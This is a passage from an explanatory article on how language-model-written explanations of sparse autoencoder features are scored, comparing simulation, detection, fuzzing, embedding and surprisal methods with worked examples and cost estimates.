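# Detection, fuzzing, embedding and intervention scoring of feature explanations

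## What is a feature explanation, and why score it without predicting activations?

A feature explanation is a short description, in ordinary language, of the text that activates one small component of a language model's internal activity. An example is "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". There are millions of these components, so language models write nearly all of the descriptions. A language model will produce a plausible description of almost anything, so researchers also need a way to grade them. The original method had a model predict the component's activity token by token. Since 2024, many researchers have used tests that need less compute and involve simpler tasks, such as picking which of five passages activates the component.

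### Features and the models that explain them

A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer has a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Interpreting these numbers one neuron at a time works badly because neurons often respond in several unrelated contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that this happens because networks store more concepts than they have neurons. A network can do this if each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, combining many neurons, and only a few concepts come up at once.

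Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to reproduce its input, with one hidden layer that is usually much wider than that input. The encoder computes hidden values f = ReLU(Wx + b) from the activation vector x, where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder rebuilds the input as a sum, x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, in which each hidden unit contributes a fixed direction d scaled by its value f. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the hidden values, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero.

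Each hidden unit is a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is fewer than one in 100,000 in the largest autoencoder. One of that autoencoder's features responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

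An autoencoder's features come without labels, so someone has to guess what each one means from where it is active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) use a language model, the explainer, to do this. They run 10 million tokens of web text through the model under study, record where each feature is non-zero, and pick 40 passages of 32 tokens each that activate it. The explainer (Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta) receives those passages with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed underneath, and writes a short explanation of the feature.

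The explanation depends heavily on which passages the explainer sees. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations led the explainer to describe buffers, things that separate or shield. Passages from the whole range of activation led it to add "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. On new text, a model using the broader explanation classified whole passages correctly 93% of the time, against 74% with the narrow one. For another feature, the broad sample produced a worse explanation, a confused account of prepositions and possession that did barely better than guessing. The strongest passages for that feature were clearly about food and leftovers.

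Both explanations came from real passages, and a reader who saw only those passages could have accepted either, so the grading has to use text that the explainer never saw. A scorer, which may be the same language model in a fresh session, receives the explanation and some held-out passages. The explanation's grade is how well the scorer predicts the feature's behaviour.

### Simulation scoring

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this scheme for ordinary neurons, with GPT-4 as explainer and scorer and the older GPT-2 XL as the model under study. The scorer reads the explanation and predicts how active the neuron is on every token of every test passage. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true values over all the tokens together, which ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how closely the two rise and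 fall together. If the true values on four tokens are 0, 0, 0, 8 and the predictions are 0, 0, 0, 5, the correlation is 1, because scale doesn't matter. If the predictions are 0, 0, 5, 5, it falls to 0.58. The test passages are usually a mix of those that activate the neuron most strongly and random ones. Cunningham and colleagues, who applied the method to sparse autoencoders, used five of each, 640 tokens in all. They explain that a purely random sample that small would contain strong activations only for the most common features.

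The early results showed that explanations badly needed testing. OpenAI's public summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, covers all 307,200 neurons of the model and reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

### What it costs

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues regarded replacing the neuron's true activity with the predicted activity, and measuring how far the model's output shifts, as the gold standard. This was too expensive to run widely, so they used correlation instead, which turned out to be a reasonable proxy. But correlation is also expensive for autoencoders with millions of features. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost at 2024 prices, assuming 100 test passages per feature.

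| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B as scorer | Same, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring needs only about 4,000 input tokens per feature and a small specialised model, which brings it to around $50 per 100,000 features.

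Simulation has two prices because the cheaper variant is not always available. It reads off all the predictions in a single pass, which requires the probabilities the scorer assigns to the tokens of its own prompt. The companies that sell access to the strongest closed models did not provide these. Cunningham and colleagues fell back on GPT-3.5 for a similar reason, as did Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. A researcher who wants a closed model as scorer, or who has no local model to run, has to use the token-by-token variant.

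Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. At the Llama prices, detection scoring for all of them would cost about $94,000, and simulation between $576,000 and $3 million. Simulation costs roughly five to thirty times as much as detection or fuzzing, a ratio that should hold up better than the dollar amounts because it comes mostly from token counts. EleutherAI, the research group that Paulo and most of his co-authors belong to, earlier estimated a ratio closer to forty, using shorter prompts and only five passages per feature.

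Scoring without predicting activations takes less compute, so researchers can also test each explanation on more passages. With simulation, they typically used only a handful per feature. Paulo and colleagues used 200 in their comparisons of explanations, of which 100 were non-activating and 100 were activating passages spread evenly from the weakest tenth of activations to the strongest. Covering this range matters because, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Top Activations*, studies with human raters usually show them only the inputs with the highest activation, which makes the results unreliable.

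### An explanation as a classifier

The cost of simulation would justify only a cheaper approximation of it. Paulo and colleagues also argue for a different target. They think an explanation should work as a binary classifier that sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not.

Their reasoning starts from sparsity. A feature is zero almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activity lies in whether it is on at all. A crude predictor that outputs the feature's average non-zero value whenever the feature is on, and zero otherwise, should therefore capture most of the variance. How much is "most"? Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, derives a formula, for another purpose, that gives an answer. Suppose a marker picks out exactly the tokens where the feature is active. Squaring Chen's expression for the correlation gives the share of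 variance that the marker captures:

(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)

Here π is the fraction of tokens marked, which is tiny for a sparse feature, and κ is the standard deviation of the non-zero activations divided by their mean. The marker captures 80% of the variance if κ is 0.5, half if κ is 1, and only a fifth if κ is 2. So the argument depends on the non-zero activations being fairly similar in size, as well as on sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues describe their features' activations as heavy-tailed (a few values are far larger than the rest), and an on-or-off marker misses much of the variance in such features.

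The better argument, to my mind's eye of the evidence, concerns false alarms.

Gao and colleagues describe a neuron, from the work of Bills and colleagues, that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" is too broad but still gets a high simulation score, probably because passages containing "don't stop" seldom contain another, unrelated "stop" that would expose the scorer's mistake. Adding random passages does not necessarily help. In the protocol of Cunningham and colleagues, even the random passages had to show some variation in the feature's activity, so the feature was active somewhere in all ten. Paulo and colleagues put activating passages at less than 0.01% of the relevant text, so a test confined to them cannot measure how well an explanation works on the rest.

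Gao and colleagues expected this failure to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific. They also found that checking for false alarms with GPT-4 simulations was too expensive, so they used explanations written as word patterns, which take little computation to check. The expense of simulation is therefore part of why researchers didn't test explanations on text where the feature is inactive.

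Judging an explanation by what it wrongly includes predates these tests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to some concept, and tests GPT-4's explanations against that standard.

Classifying a feature as active or inactive, instead of predicting its activation, discards information about how strongly it is active. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little and note that the largest affect the model's behaviour most. An explanation can therefore score lower for missing activations that hardly matter.

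### The five replacements

Paulo and colleagues proposed five tests. In detection scoring, the scorer classifies whole passages by whether they activate the feature. In fuzzing scoring, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the scorer classifies passages by whether those tokens fit the explanation. Embedding scoring uses a model that turns texts into vectors, and ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the explanation's. Surprisal scoring ranks passages by how much the explanation helps a base model, one trained only to continue text, to predict them. These four tests use the explanation as a classifier, but in intervention scoring, researchers change the feature while the model generates text and grade the explanation by how well it fits the change in the output.

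### Reading the numbers

Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a scorer judges 10 activating and 10 non-activating passages, and accepts 9 of the activating ones and 3 of the others. Recall is the share of activating passages accepted, 9 out of 10, or 0.9. Precision is the share of accepted passages that are activating, 9 out of 12, or 0.75. For the "don't stop" neuron, the explanation "stop" has high recall and low precision. The explanation "stop, but only after don't" would have low recall and high precision.

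Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating passages accepted (0.9) and the share of non-activating passages rejected (0.7), which gives 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5. The averaging matters when the groups differ in size. EleutherAI's early detection tests used 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones per feature. A scorer that accepted every passage would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5.

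Precision, unlike balanced accuracy, depends heavily on the share of passages that activate the feature. Suppose the same scorer runs on 100,000 passages of ordinary text, of which one in 1,000 activates the feature. It would accept 90 of the 100 activating passages and about 30,000 of the others. Its balanced accuracy would still be 0.8, but its precision would fall to 0.3%.

Embedding and surprisal scoring give each passage a number instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and the usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher number than a random non-activating one. If two activating passages get 0.8 and 0.4, and two non-activating ones get 0.5 and 0.1, the activating passage has the higher number in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would again give 0.5 on average.

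A score of 0.7 means different things in detection and simulation, because chance is 0.5 for detection and 0 for simulation. Researchers can instead compare how two tests rank the same explanations, using Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If one test ranks four explanations 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the Spearman correlation is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

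Researchers use these scores to compare autoencoders and explainers, as Chen notes, so it matters whether the tests agree with each other and with people about which explanations are better. If the tests disagree with each other, the choice of test can decide which autoencoder or explainer scores higher. Agreement among tests cannot replace a comparison with human judgement, because several tests could miss the same flaws and still rank explanations alike.

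## How do detection and fuzzing work, and what does each catch?

The scorer judges whole passages in detection and highlighted tokens in fuzzing, so an explanation can score perfectly on one test and no better than chance on the other.

### Detection

Paulo and colleagues mix 100 activating passages, 10 from each tenth of the activation range, with 100 random non-activating ones. Each passage is 32 tokens, or roughly 20 to 25 words. The scorer sees five shuffled passages at a time, so testing one explanation takes 40 calls.

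Every call opens with the same preamble. Paulo and colleagues ask the scorer to act as a meticulous linguistics researcher, decide which passages have the feature that the explanation describes, and reply with only a list of ones and zeros. A few solved examples follow, then the explanation being tested and its five passages. The preamble makes up about 70% of the scorer's input, so caching it lowers the price further.

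The solved examples are inconsistent about how literally the scorer should take an explanation. In one, the explanation is about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position". The answer accepts a passage about tackles and a guard but rejects one about a defensive end, even though none of these is a tight end. The instructions also include a line about mislabelled tokens left over from fuzzing, although detection passages have no labels. Scoring still seems to work, since the median score over some 500 features was 0.74, against 0.51 for explanations that belonged to other features.

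The activating passages cover the whole range of activation strengths, so researchers can see where an explanation fails. Accuracy falls towards the weakest tenths, and it falls fastest for explanations that the explainer wrote from the strongest passages alone. Some of these errors may not reflect flaws in the explanation, because weak activations may mean less, a suspicion EleutherAI shares with Templeton and colleagues in the July 2024 post that introduced detection and fuzzing.

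Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object to testing explanations by whether a feature is active, because random text may contain no activating passages for a rare feature, leaving nothing to test the explanation against. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and its activations are independent, 100 random passages of 32 tokens will miss it 73% of the time. But Paulo and colleagues deliberately select activating passages, so the objection doesn't apply to detection as they run it.

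Rare features are hard to score because it is hard to find passages that activate them. Paulo and colleagues studied autoencoders with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features in a layer were never active in 10 million tokens of web text, and 30% (including those) were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the autoencoders' training data, the shares fell to 1% and 15%. Nobody can score an explanation of a feature that has no known activations, so an average detection score leaves such features out.

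### Fuzzing

Fuzzing also uses batches of five and answers of 1 or 0, but it marks tokens in each item. The marks surround the tokens on which the feature is active in positive items, and other tokens in negative items. Paulo and colleagues tell the scorer that every marked token has to fit the explanation, and that a batch may contain any mix of right and wrong items. In one of their solved examples, the explanation is about football positions. The marks surround "defensive", which fits, and "to the", which doesn't, so the right answer is 0.

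EleutherAI borrowed the name "fuzzing" from software testing, where it means feeding a program malformed input to expose its bugs. Of the new tests, fuzzing is the closest to simulation. Because features are so sparse, simulation is mostly a matter of identifying the few tokens with nonzero activations. A fuzzing item gives the scorer a candidate set of these tokens to judge, which is easier than finding them.

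### Ten passages and four explanations

EleutherAI uses a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate how an explanation can go wrong. The feature is very similar to the neuron that Gao and colleagues described. The ten passages below are invented and much shorter than real ones. Bold type shows where the marks go in fuzzing. In detection, the scorer sees the same passages without marks.

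| Passage | Is the feature active? |
|---|---|
| Please don't **stop** the music | Yes |
| We don't **stop** for lunch on Fridays | Yes |
| If you don't **stop** now, you'll be sorry | Yes |
| The rain won't **stop** before noon | Yes |
| My phone won't **stop** ringing | Yes |
| She **waited** at the bus stop | No |
| The **train** will stop at Leeds | No |
| Stir the **flour** in gently | No |
| Shares closed **higher** on Tuesday | No |
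| I don't like cold **soup** | No |

Suppose the scorer applies every explanation literally. In detection, an explanation that is too broad, "the word 'stop'", makes it accept all five activating passages but also two of the five non-activating ones, the bus stop and the train. The balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. An explanation that is too narrow, "'stop' after 'don't'", makes it reject all five non-activating passages but miss two activating ones, the rain and the phone, which gives (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8. The two explanations get the same score despite having opposite faults, and differ only in precision (0.71 for the broad one, 1 for the narrow one) and recall (1 and 0.6).

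In fuzzing, the broad explanation gets a perfect score because the marked token is "stop" in every positive item and never in a negative one. The bus and train passages contain "stop", but other tokens are marked in them, so they don't lower the score. The narrow explanation still gets the two "won't" passages wrong and scores 0.8.

An explanation can pick the right passages but the wrong token, as in "the words 'don't' and 'won't' when 'stop' comes next". Detection gives this explanation a perfect score because those words occur in exactly the passages that activate the feature, and the scorer doesn't have to identify the token responsible. In fuzzing, the scorer sees "stop" marked, which doesn't match the explanation, and rejects all ten items. The score is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

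| Explanation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "don't" or "won't" before "stop" (wrong token) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the correct explanation gets a perfect score on both tests. Paulo and colleagues therefore advise running both, because a gap between the two scores can reveal that the scorer is answering correctly for the wrong reason. They describe a real feature whose explanation scored 0.9 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection.

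Fuzzing overlooks context, which matters more for some features than for others. Some features are active on a token wherever it occurs, so an explanation that names the token is complete. EleutherAI tested for this in GPT-2 by placing an activating token among 19 random ones and checking whether the feature was still active. In a sample of 1,000 features, a substantial share of those in the early layers stayed active. Fuzzing alone might be enough for such features, but it would be a poor choice for the "stop" feature.

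### Random passages are too easy

The worked example makes detection look more sensitive than it would usually be, because two of its five non-activating passages contain the word "stop", and few random web passages would. If one passage in 200 contains the word, a sample of 100 random passages will include at least one such passage only about 40% of the time. Each one lowers the balanced accuracy of the broad explanation, "The word 'stop'", by just half a percentage point. That explanation would therefore score 0.99 or better, and detection would miss the fault it seemed to catch in the example. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in a particular context.

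The remedy is to use hard negatives, passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. EleutherAI tried taking them from similar features. Large autoencoders tend to split one concept among several features with nearly the same decoder direction, so a vague explanation of one feature should also fit passages that activate its neighbours. For each feature, the team found the ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align, and used the passages that most strongly activated those neighbours as the non-activating items in detection.

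Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. It recovered as the team moved to more distant neighbours, as one would expect if the explanations described the right neighbourhood but not the specific feature.

The drop probably exaggerates the problem, though. Similar features are often active on the same passages, and EleutherAI did not remove the overlaps, so some of the supposed negatives must have activated the feature. The scorer was marked wrong for correctly accepting them. Without a count of the overlaps, we can't tell how much of the drop they explain. I still expect a good part of it to be real, because the "stop" arithmetic shows how easily an explanation can score well against random passages.

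EleutherAI now offers another source of hard negatives in delphi, its open-source library for writing and scoring explanations. The library searches the passages on which the feature is zero for those whose text embeddings are closest to those of the activating passages. This avoids the overlap problem because the feature is inactive on every negative. But the search matches passages by meaning rather than wording. For the "stop" feature, it might return passages about people who keep going and none about bus stops, so the explanation "the word 'stop'" would pass again.

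When a user selects these negatives, delphi automatically changes the explainer to one that sees non-activating passages as well as activating ones. A difference between scores with and without these negatives could therefore come from the new explanations or the new test.

### Where to put the wrong marks

Fuzzing needs its own negative examples, and the way they are made has changed since 2024. In the original version, EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each tenth of the activation range and marked five correctly and two incorrectly, giving 50 positive and 20 negative items. In each incorrect item, the team marked random tokens where the feature's activation was zero, matching the average number of marked tokens per passage. A negative might be "Please don't stop the **music**".

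When the team inspected individual features, they found that detection and fuzzing largely agreed about the activating passages, but that fuzzing, with Llama 3 70B as the scorer, "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". They suspected that the task was too hard for the model, which worried them because random tokens should be easy to reject.

This kind of failure limits the maximum score. If the scorer rejects only 4 of the 20 incorrect items, even a perfect explanation can't score above (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. Differences between explanations then come mostly from the positive items, so the test measures little besides recall.

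One likely cause is that the passages still fit the explanation. "Please don't stop the **music**" fits "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" except that the marks are on the wrong word, and a scorer that relies more on the sentence than on the marks will accept it.

Paulo and colleagues instead took the negative items from non-activating passages. EleutherAI's current library supports both designs. By default, it marks tokens in non-activating passages, while the "active" setting marks the wrong tokens in activating passages, as in the 2024 post.

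| Version | Positive items | Negative items | Passages behind the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's post, July 2024 | 50 | 20 | Activating, with marks on the wrong tokens |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 | 100 | Non-activating |
| delphi, default setting | Adjustable | Adjustable | Non-activating, with marks on some tokens |
| delphi, "active" setting | Adjustable | Adjustable | Activating, with marks on the wrong tokens |

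The default is easier, and it gives something up. Take a scorer that ignores the marks and simply judges whether the passage fits the explanation. On the ten passages above it would get full marks with the correct explanation, and also with the one that names "don't" and "won't", which fuzzing is supposed to catch. Fuzzing would have turned into detection. Under the "active" setting the same scorer would accept every item and get 0.5. So the setting on which the 2024 scorer did badly is also the one that checks whether the scorer looks at the marks at all. (Random marks have a further weakness, in that they can look out of place to a scorer that disregards the explanation.)

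The median fuzzing score in Paulo and colleagues' main experiments was 0.76, so the paper's version of the test separates positive from negative items reasonably well. This doesn't show that scorers have learned to reject misplaced marks, because the negatives changed between the post and the paper, and the scorer changed from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

Neither setting catches the broad explanation of the "stop" feature. The item "She waited at the bus **stop**" would catch it, because it marks the right word in the wrong context. In 2024, EleutherAI proposed a similar test in which a language model rewrites the context around the activating token before the token is marked, to see how much the explanation depends on context. The team also proposed replacing the activating token with a synonym that leaves the feature at zero. If "don't **quit**" doesn't activate the feature, for example, that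 item would show that an explanation such as "refusals to give up" is too broad.

### The versions in wide use

Many published scores come from variants of these tests, and the variants differ enough that the same number can mean different things.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a detection test among its eight evaluations for comparing autoencoders. For each feature, GPT-4o mini reads an explanation and 14 shuffled passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. Ten of the passages are random, two are the strongest activating passages, and the researchers sample the other two with probability proportional to activation. The passages come from 128-token contexts, four times as long as those Paulo and colleagues use.

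SAEBench's score is plain accuracy, so a judge that answered "no" every time would get 10 out of 14 passages right, or 0.71. An explanation that helped the judge find only the two strongest passages would get 0.86, although its balanced accuracy would be 0.75. A score of 0.8 is therefore respectable as balanced accuracy, but in SAEBench it is not far above the 0.71 for always answering "no". The sampling also favours explanations of strong activations, because it seldom includes passages with weak ones.

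With 14 items, one mistake moves a feature's score by about seven percentage points, which is too coarse for ranking individual explanations. But Karvonen and colleagues compare whole autoencoders by averaging scores across 1,000 features, and the average is much steadier. The small test also keeps the evaluation to about nine minutes per autoencoder on a single consumer graphics card, which matters because the project has evaluated more than 200 of them.

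Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts autoencoder features and their explanations, stores a fuzzing score that follows the paper's design. The scoring process samples 10 passages from each of 10 activation bands, plus 100 non-activating passages. It marks random tokens in the non-activating passages, in the same proportion as in the activating ones. The score is balanced accuracy. The scorer runs at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in its answers, so a second run may give a different score.

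A draft update to Neuronpedia's code also lets its server run detection and fuzzing, using delphi's own scorers with five passages per call. Whoever requests a score supplies the passages, and a request with no non-activating passages returns a score of zero. A zero from this server can therefore result from the missing passages rather than from a bad explanation.

The same caution applies to scores from different years. EleutherAI keeps the paper's code in a separate branch of delphi and continues to change the main branch, so someone who installs the library today may not be running the published test.

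### Rating texts before looking at the feature

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded scale rather than a yes-or-no answer, so the rater can mark partial matches. The rater, usually GPT-4o mini, gives each text a 0 if the concept in the explanation is absent, a 1 if it is partly or vaguely present, and a 2 if it is clearly present. It is instructed to choose the lower rating when in doubt.

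For each feature, the researchers take 500 sentences from a large collection of text. Fifty come from the strongest activations, and the other 450 come from four bands that cover the rest of the range. The rater judges 15 sentences at a time. The researchers then discard the sentences rated 1, which leaves sentences that have the concept and sentences that don't, and compare how strongly the feature responds to each group. Detection starts from the feature's activity and tests whether the scorer can predict it, while this method starts from the ratings and takes the strength of the activation into account.

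Responsiveness measures whether texts with the concept tend to have higher activations. Leaving ties aside,

responsiveness = |2 × AUROC − 1|

The score runs from 0 at chance to 1 at perfect separation. The absolute value accounts for neurons whose activation drops when a concept is present. Ties complicate the score for sparse features, because many texts share an activation of exactly zero and the published formula counts a tie as a loss.

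Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations belong to the concept. It is the average precision, calculated by ranking the texts from highest activation to lowest, taking the precision at each text that contains the concept, and averaging those values. A purity near 1 means that almost no text without the concept activates the feature as strongly as the texts with it.

An explanation can score high on responsiveness but low on purity when it describes something that activates the feature but leaves out what activates it most. Imagine 10 texts with the concept, all with an activation of about 5, and 490 without it. Ten of the 490 have an activation of 8, because the feature also responds to an unrelated topic, and the other 480 have zero. The texts with the concept have the higher activation in 98% of pairs, so responsiveness is 0.96. But the ten highest activations all belong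 to the other topic, so precision is 1/11 at the first text with the concept and rises to only 10/20 at the last, which gives a purity of 0.33.

Discarding the 1s is easy to defend because raters often disagree about them. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but only 45% of those it rated 1. However, the rule also discards the borderline texts, which are the most likely to reveal that an explanation is slightly wrong. GPT-4o gave 24,766 ratings of 1 and 19,716 of 2, so the rule removes more than half of the texts in which GPT-4o found any trace of the concept.

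A slightly wrong explanation can score well. One of the features that Puri and colleagues examined responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". The explanation still scored high on both responsiveness and purity. This is the same problem as in the "stop" example, but with a real feature and a different formula. A separate measure, clarity, revealed the error. To measure clarity, a language model writes new texts from the explanation, and the researchers check whether those texts activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does. A model given only the word "belt" will write about trousers and car seats rather than use the expression that the feature responds to.

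EleutherAI had tried a similar test in 2024. It asked a model to write ten texts for each explanation, and for a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts failed to activate the feature. An explanation that is too narrow could still pass this test, because the model might put "don't" before every "stop" and never try "won't".

The choice of variant may affect which autoencoders score better. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores on their detection test generally rose as autoencoders grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Paulo and colleagues likewise report a median detection score of 0.70 for autoencoders with 16,000 features and 0.74 for those with 131,000. On Puri and colleagues' measures, however, larger autoencoders scored lower. For the explanations on Neuronpedia, going from 16,000 to 65,000 features lowered responsiveness from 0.67 to 0.64, purity from 0.60 to 0.56,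 and clarity from 0.43 to 0.29.

Puri and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to describe exactly. If so, random negatives would hide the problem, because a roughly right explanation is enough to reject an unrelated passage. The three groups also used different autoencoders and explanations, so differences between their tests may not explain the whole disagreement. Running detection with hard negatives on autoencoders of several sizes would help settle it.

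## What do embedding similarity and surprisal measure?

Embedding scoring and surprisal scoring rank passages by a number instead of asking a language model to judge them. That number depends mostly on whether the passage and the explanation share a topic, so a high score is good evidence that the explanation has the right topic but weak evidence that it has the right word.

### The explanation as a search query

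An embedding model maps texts with similar meanings to vectors that point in similar directions. Many search engines use one to find the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Paulo and colleagues treat the explanation as the query and the passages as the documents. If the explanation is good, the passages that activate the feature should rank above the others.

They embed each passage whole. The explanation goes in behind a short instruction, "Retrieve sentences that could be related to the interpretation", which already sets a loose target. They then compute the cosine similarity between the explanation's vector q and each passage's vector d:

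cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The example below uses invented similarities for the "stop" feature again, with its correct explanation, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'".

| Passage | Is the feature active? | Similarity to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop the music | Yes | 0.52 |
| My phone won't stop ringing | Yes | 0.44 |
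| The rain won't stop before noon | Yes | 0.31 |
| She waited at the bus stop | No | 0.47 |
| Stir the flour in gently | No | 0.12 |
| Shares closed higher on Tuesday | No | 0.09 |

There are nine ways to pair an activating passage with a non-activating one. The music passage scores higher than all three non-activating passages. The phone and rain passages each score higher than two of them but lower than the bus stop passage. The activating passage therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC depends only on the order of the similarities, so it requires no cut-off and would not change if every similarity rose by 0.2. But a scorer that applied the explanation literally would have rejected the bus stop passage.

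Paulo and colleagues tested embedding scoring with Stella, a 400-million-parameter embedding model, on the same mix of passages as in detection. The median explanation scored about 0.68, compared with 0.51 for explanations of other features. A 7-billion-parameter model gave similar scores, though the researchers think the comparison deserves more work.

The spread of embedding scores is more informative than the medians. A cut-off at 0.57 would reject three-quarters of the mismatched explanations, but also a quarter of the genuine ones. Detection separates the two groups better, since the bottom quarter of genuine explanations ends at 0.63 and the top quarter of mismatched ones starts at 0.58. Some of the genuine explanations with low embedding scores are surely bad, but others may just describe the kind of feature that embeddings handle poorly.

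### One vector per passage

Embedding scoring gives each passage a single vector, which doesn't record which token activated the feature. If one feature is active on "stop" in "Please don't stop the music" and another on "music", the passage counts as activating for both, and its vector is the same in both tests. The wrong-token explanation, "the words 'don't' and 'won't' when 'stop' comes next", does no better than guessing in fuzzing. In embedding scoring it would probably do about as well as the correct explanation, because the two use nearly the same words.

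Detection doesn't show the scorer the activating token either. But a language model that reads the passage can check whether "stop" follows "don't", while an embedding model gives only a degree of closeness. Some words affect that closeness much more than others. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) traces the sentence vectors of a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to individual words, and finds that nouns, verbs and proper nouns contribute most and punctuation far less. Stella is a different model, but *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks* (2023) reports a similar pattern in two other models, which give more weight to content words than to determiners, conjunctions and prepositions.

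Embedding similarity also handles negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. This is a problem for the "stop" feature, since negation is what distinguishes "the rain won't stop" from "the train will stop", and for any explanation that lists exceptions. For example, I expect the embedding of "food, but not desserts" to be quite close to that of a passage about cake.

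The test favours explanations that name a subject, such as food or banking, over those that name a function word or a grammatical pattern. This is because an explanation of a grammatical feature is about grammar, but few of the passages that activate the feature are.

Paulo and colleagues give an example of each kind of disagreement. One feature is active on the word "plus", and its explanation is about logical operators and conjunctions. Its activating passages include ones about installation costs, potato bread and a Wonder Woman comic. The simulation score was 0.73 because the scorer could find the right token, but the embedding score was 0.43, worse than chance. Another feature's explanation is about words that connect clauses or indicate movement. Most of its activating passages mention motion, so the embedding score was 0.74, but the simulation score was only 0.04 because the scorer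 chose the wrong tokens. Paulo and colleagues picked these two features to illustrate disagreements, so the examples don't show how common such cases are.

### Surprisal

To measure how much an explanation helps a base model to predict a passage, Paulo and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. For a passage x and an explanation z, they compute

information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

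where z₀ is a fixed default explanation, "Various unrelated sentences". The log probability of a passage is the sum, over its tokens, of the log probability that the model gives each token after reading everything before it. The information value is therefore the drop in the model's total prediction loss when the real explanation replaces the default.

A base model doesn't follow instructions, so the prompt has to look like a document that the model would continue. The prompt opens with a line introducing a description of a text feature and a list of examples that contain it. Several solved cases follow, each with a description and a few matching sentences. Some descriptions are about subjects (the Antichrist and the Apocalypse, banks) and some are about form (four-digit years, "The" at the start of a sentence). The explanation and the passage under test come last, in the same format.

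The default explanation serves as a baseline because some passages are easy to predict whatever the explanation. The following invented example uses the explanation "text related to banking and financial institutions" and natural logarithms.

| Passage | Is the feature active? | log p with the explanation | log p with the default | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank raised its overdraft fees | Yes | −31 | −38 | 7 |
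| She sat on the board of a credit union | Yes | −36 | −39 | 3 |
| The river burst its banks at dawn | No | −35 | −36 | 1 |
| Happy birthday to you | No | −9 | −8 | −1 |

Ranking by information value puts both activating passages first and gives an AUROC of 1. Ranking by log p with the explanation alone would put the birthday line first only because it is well known, and the AUROC would be 0.25.

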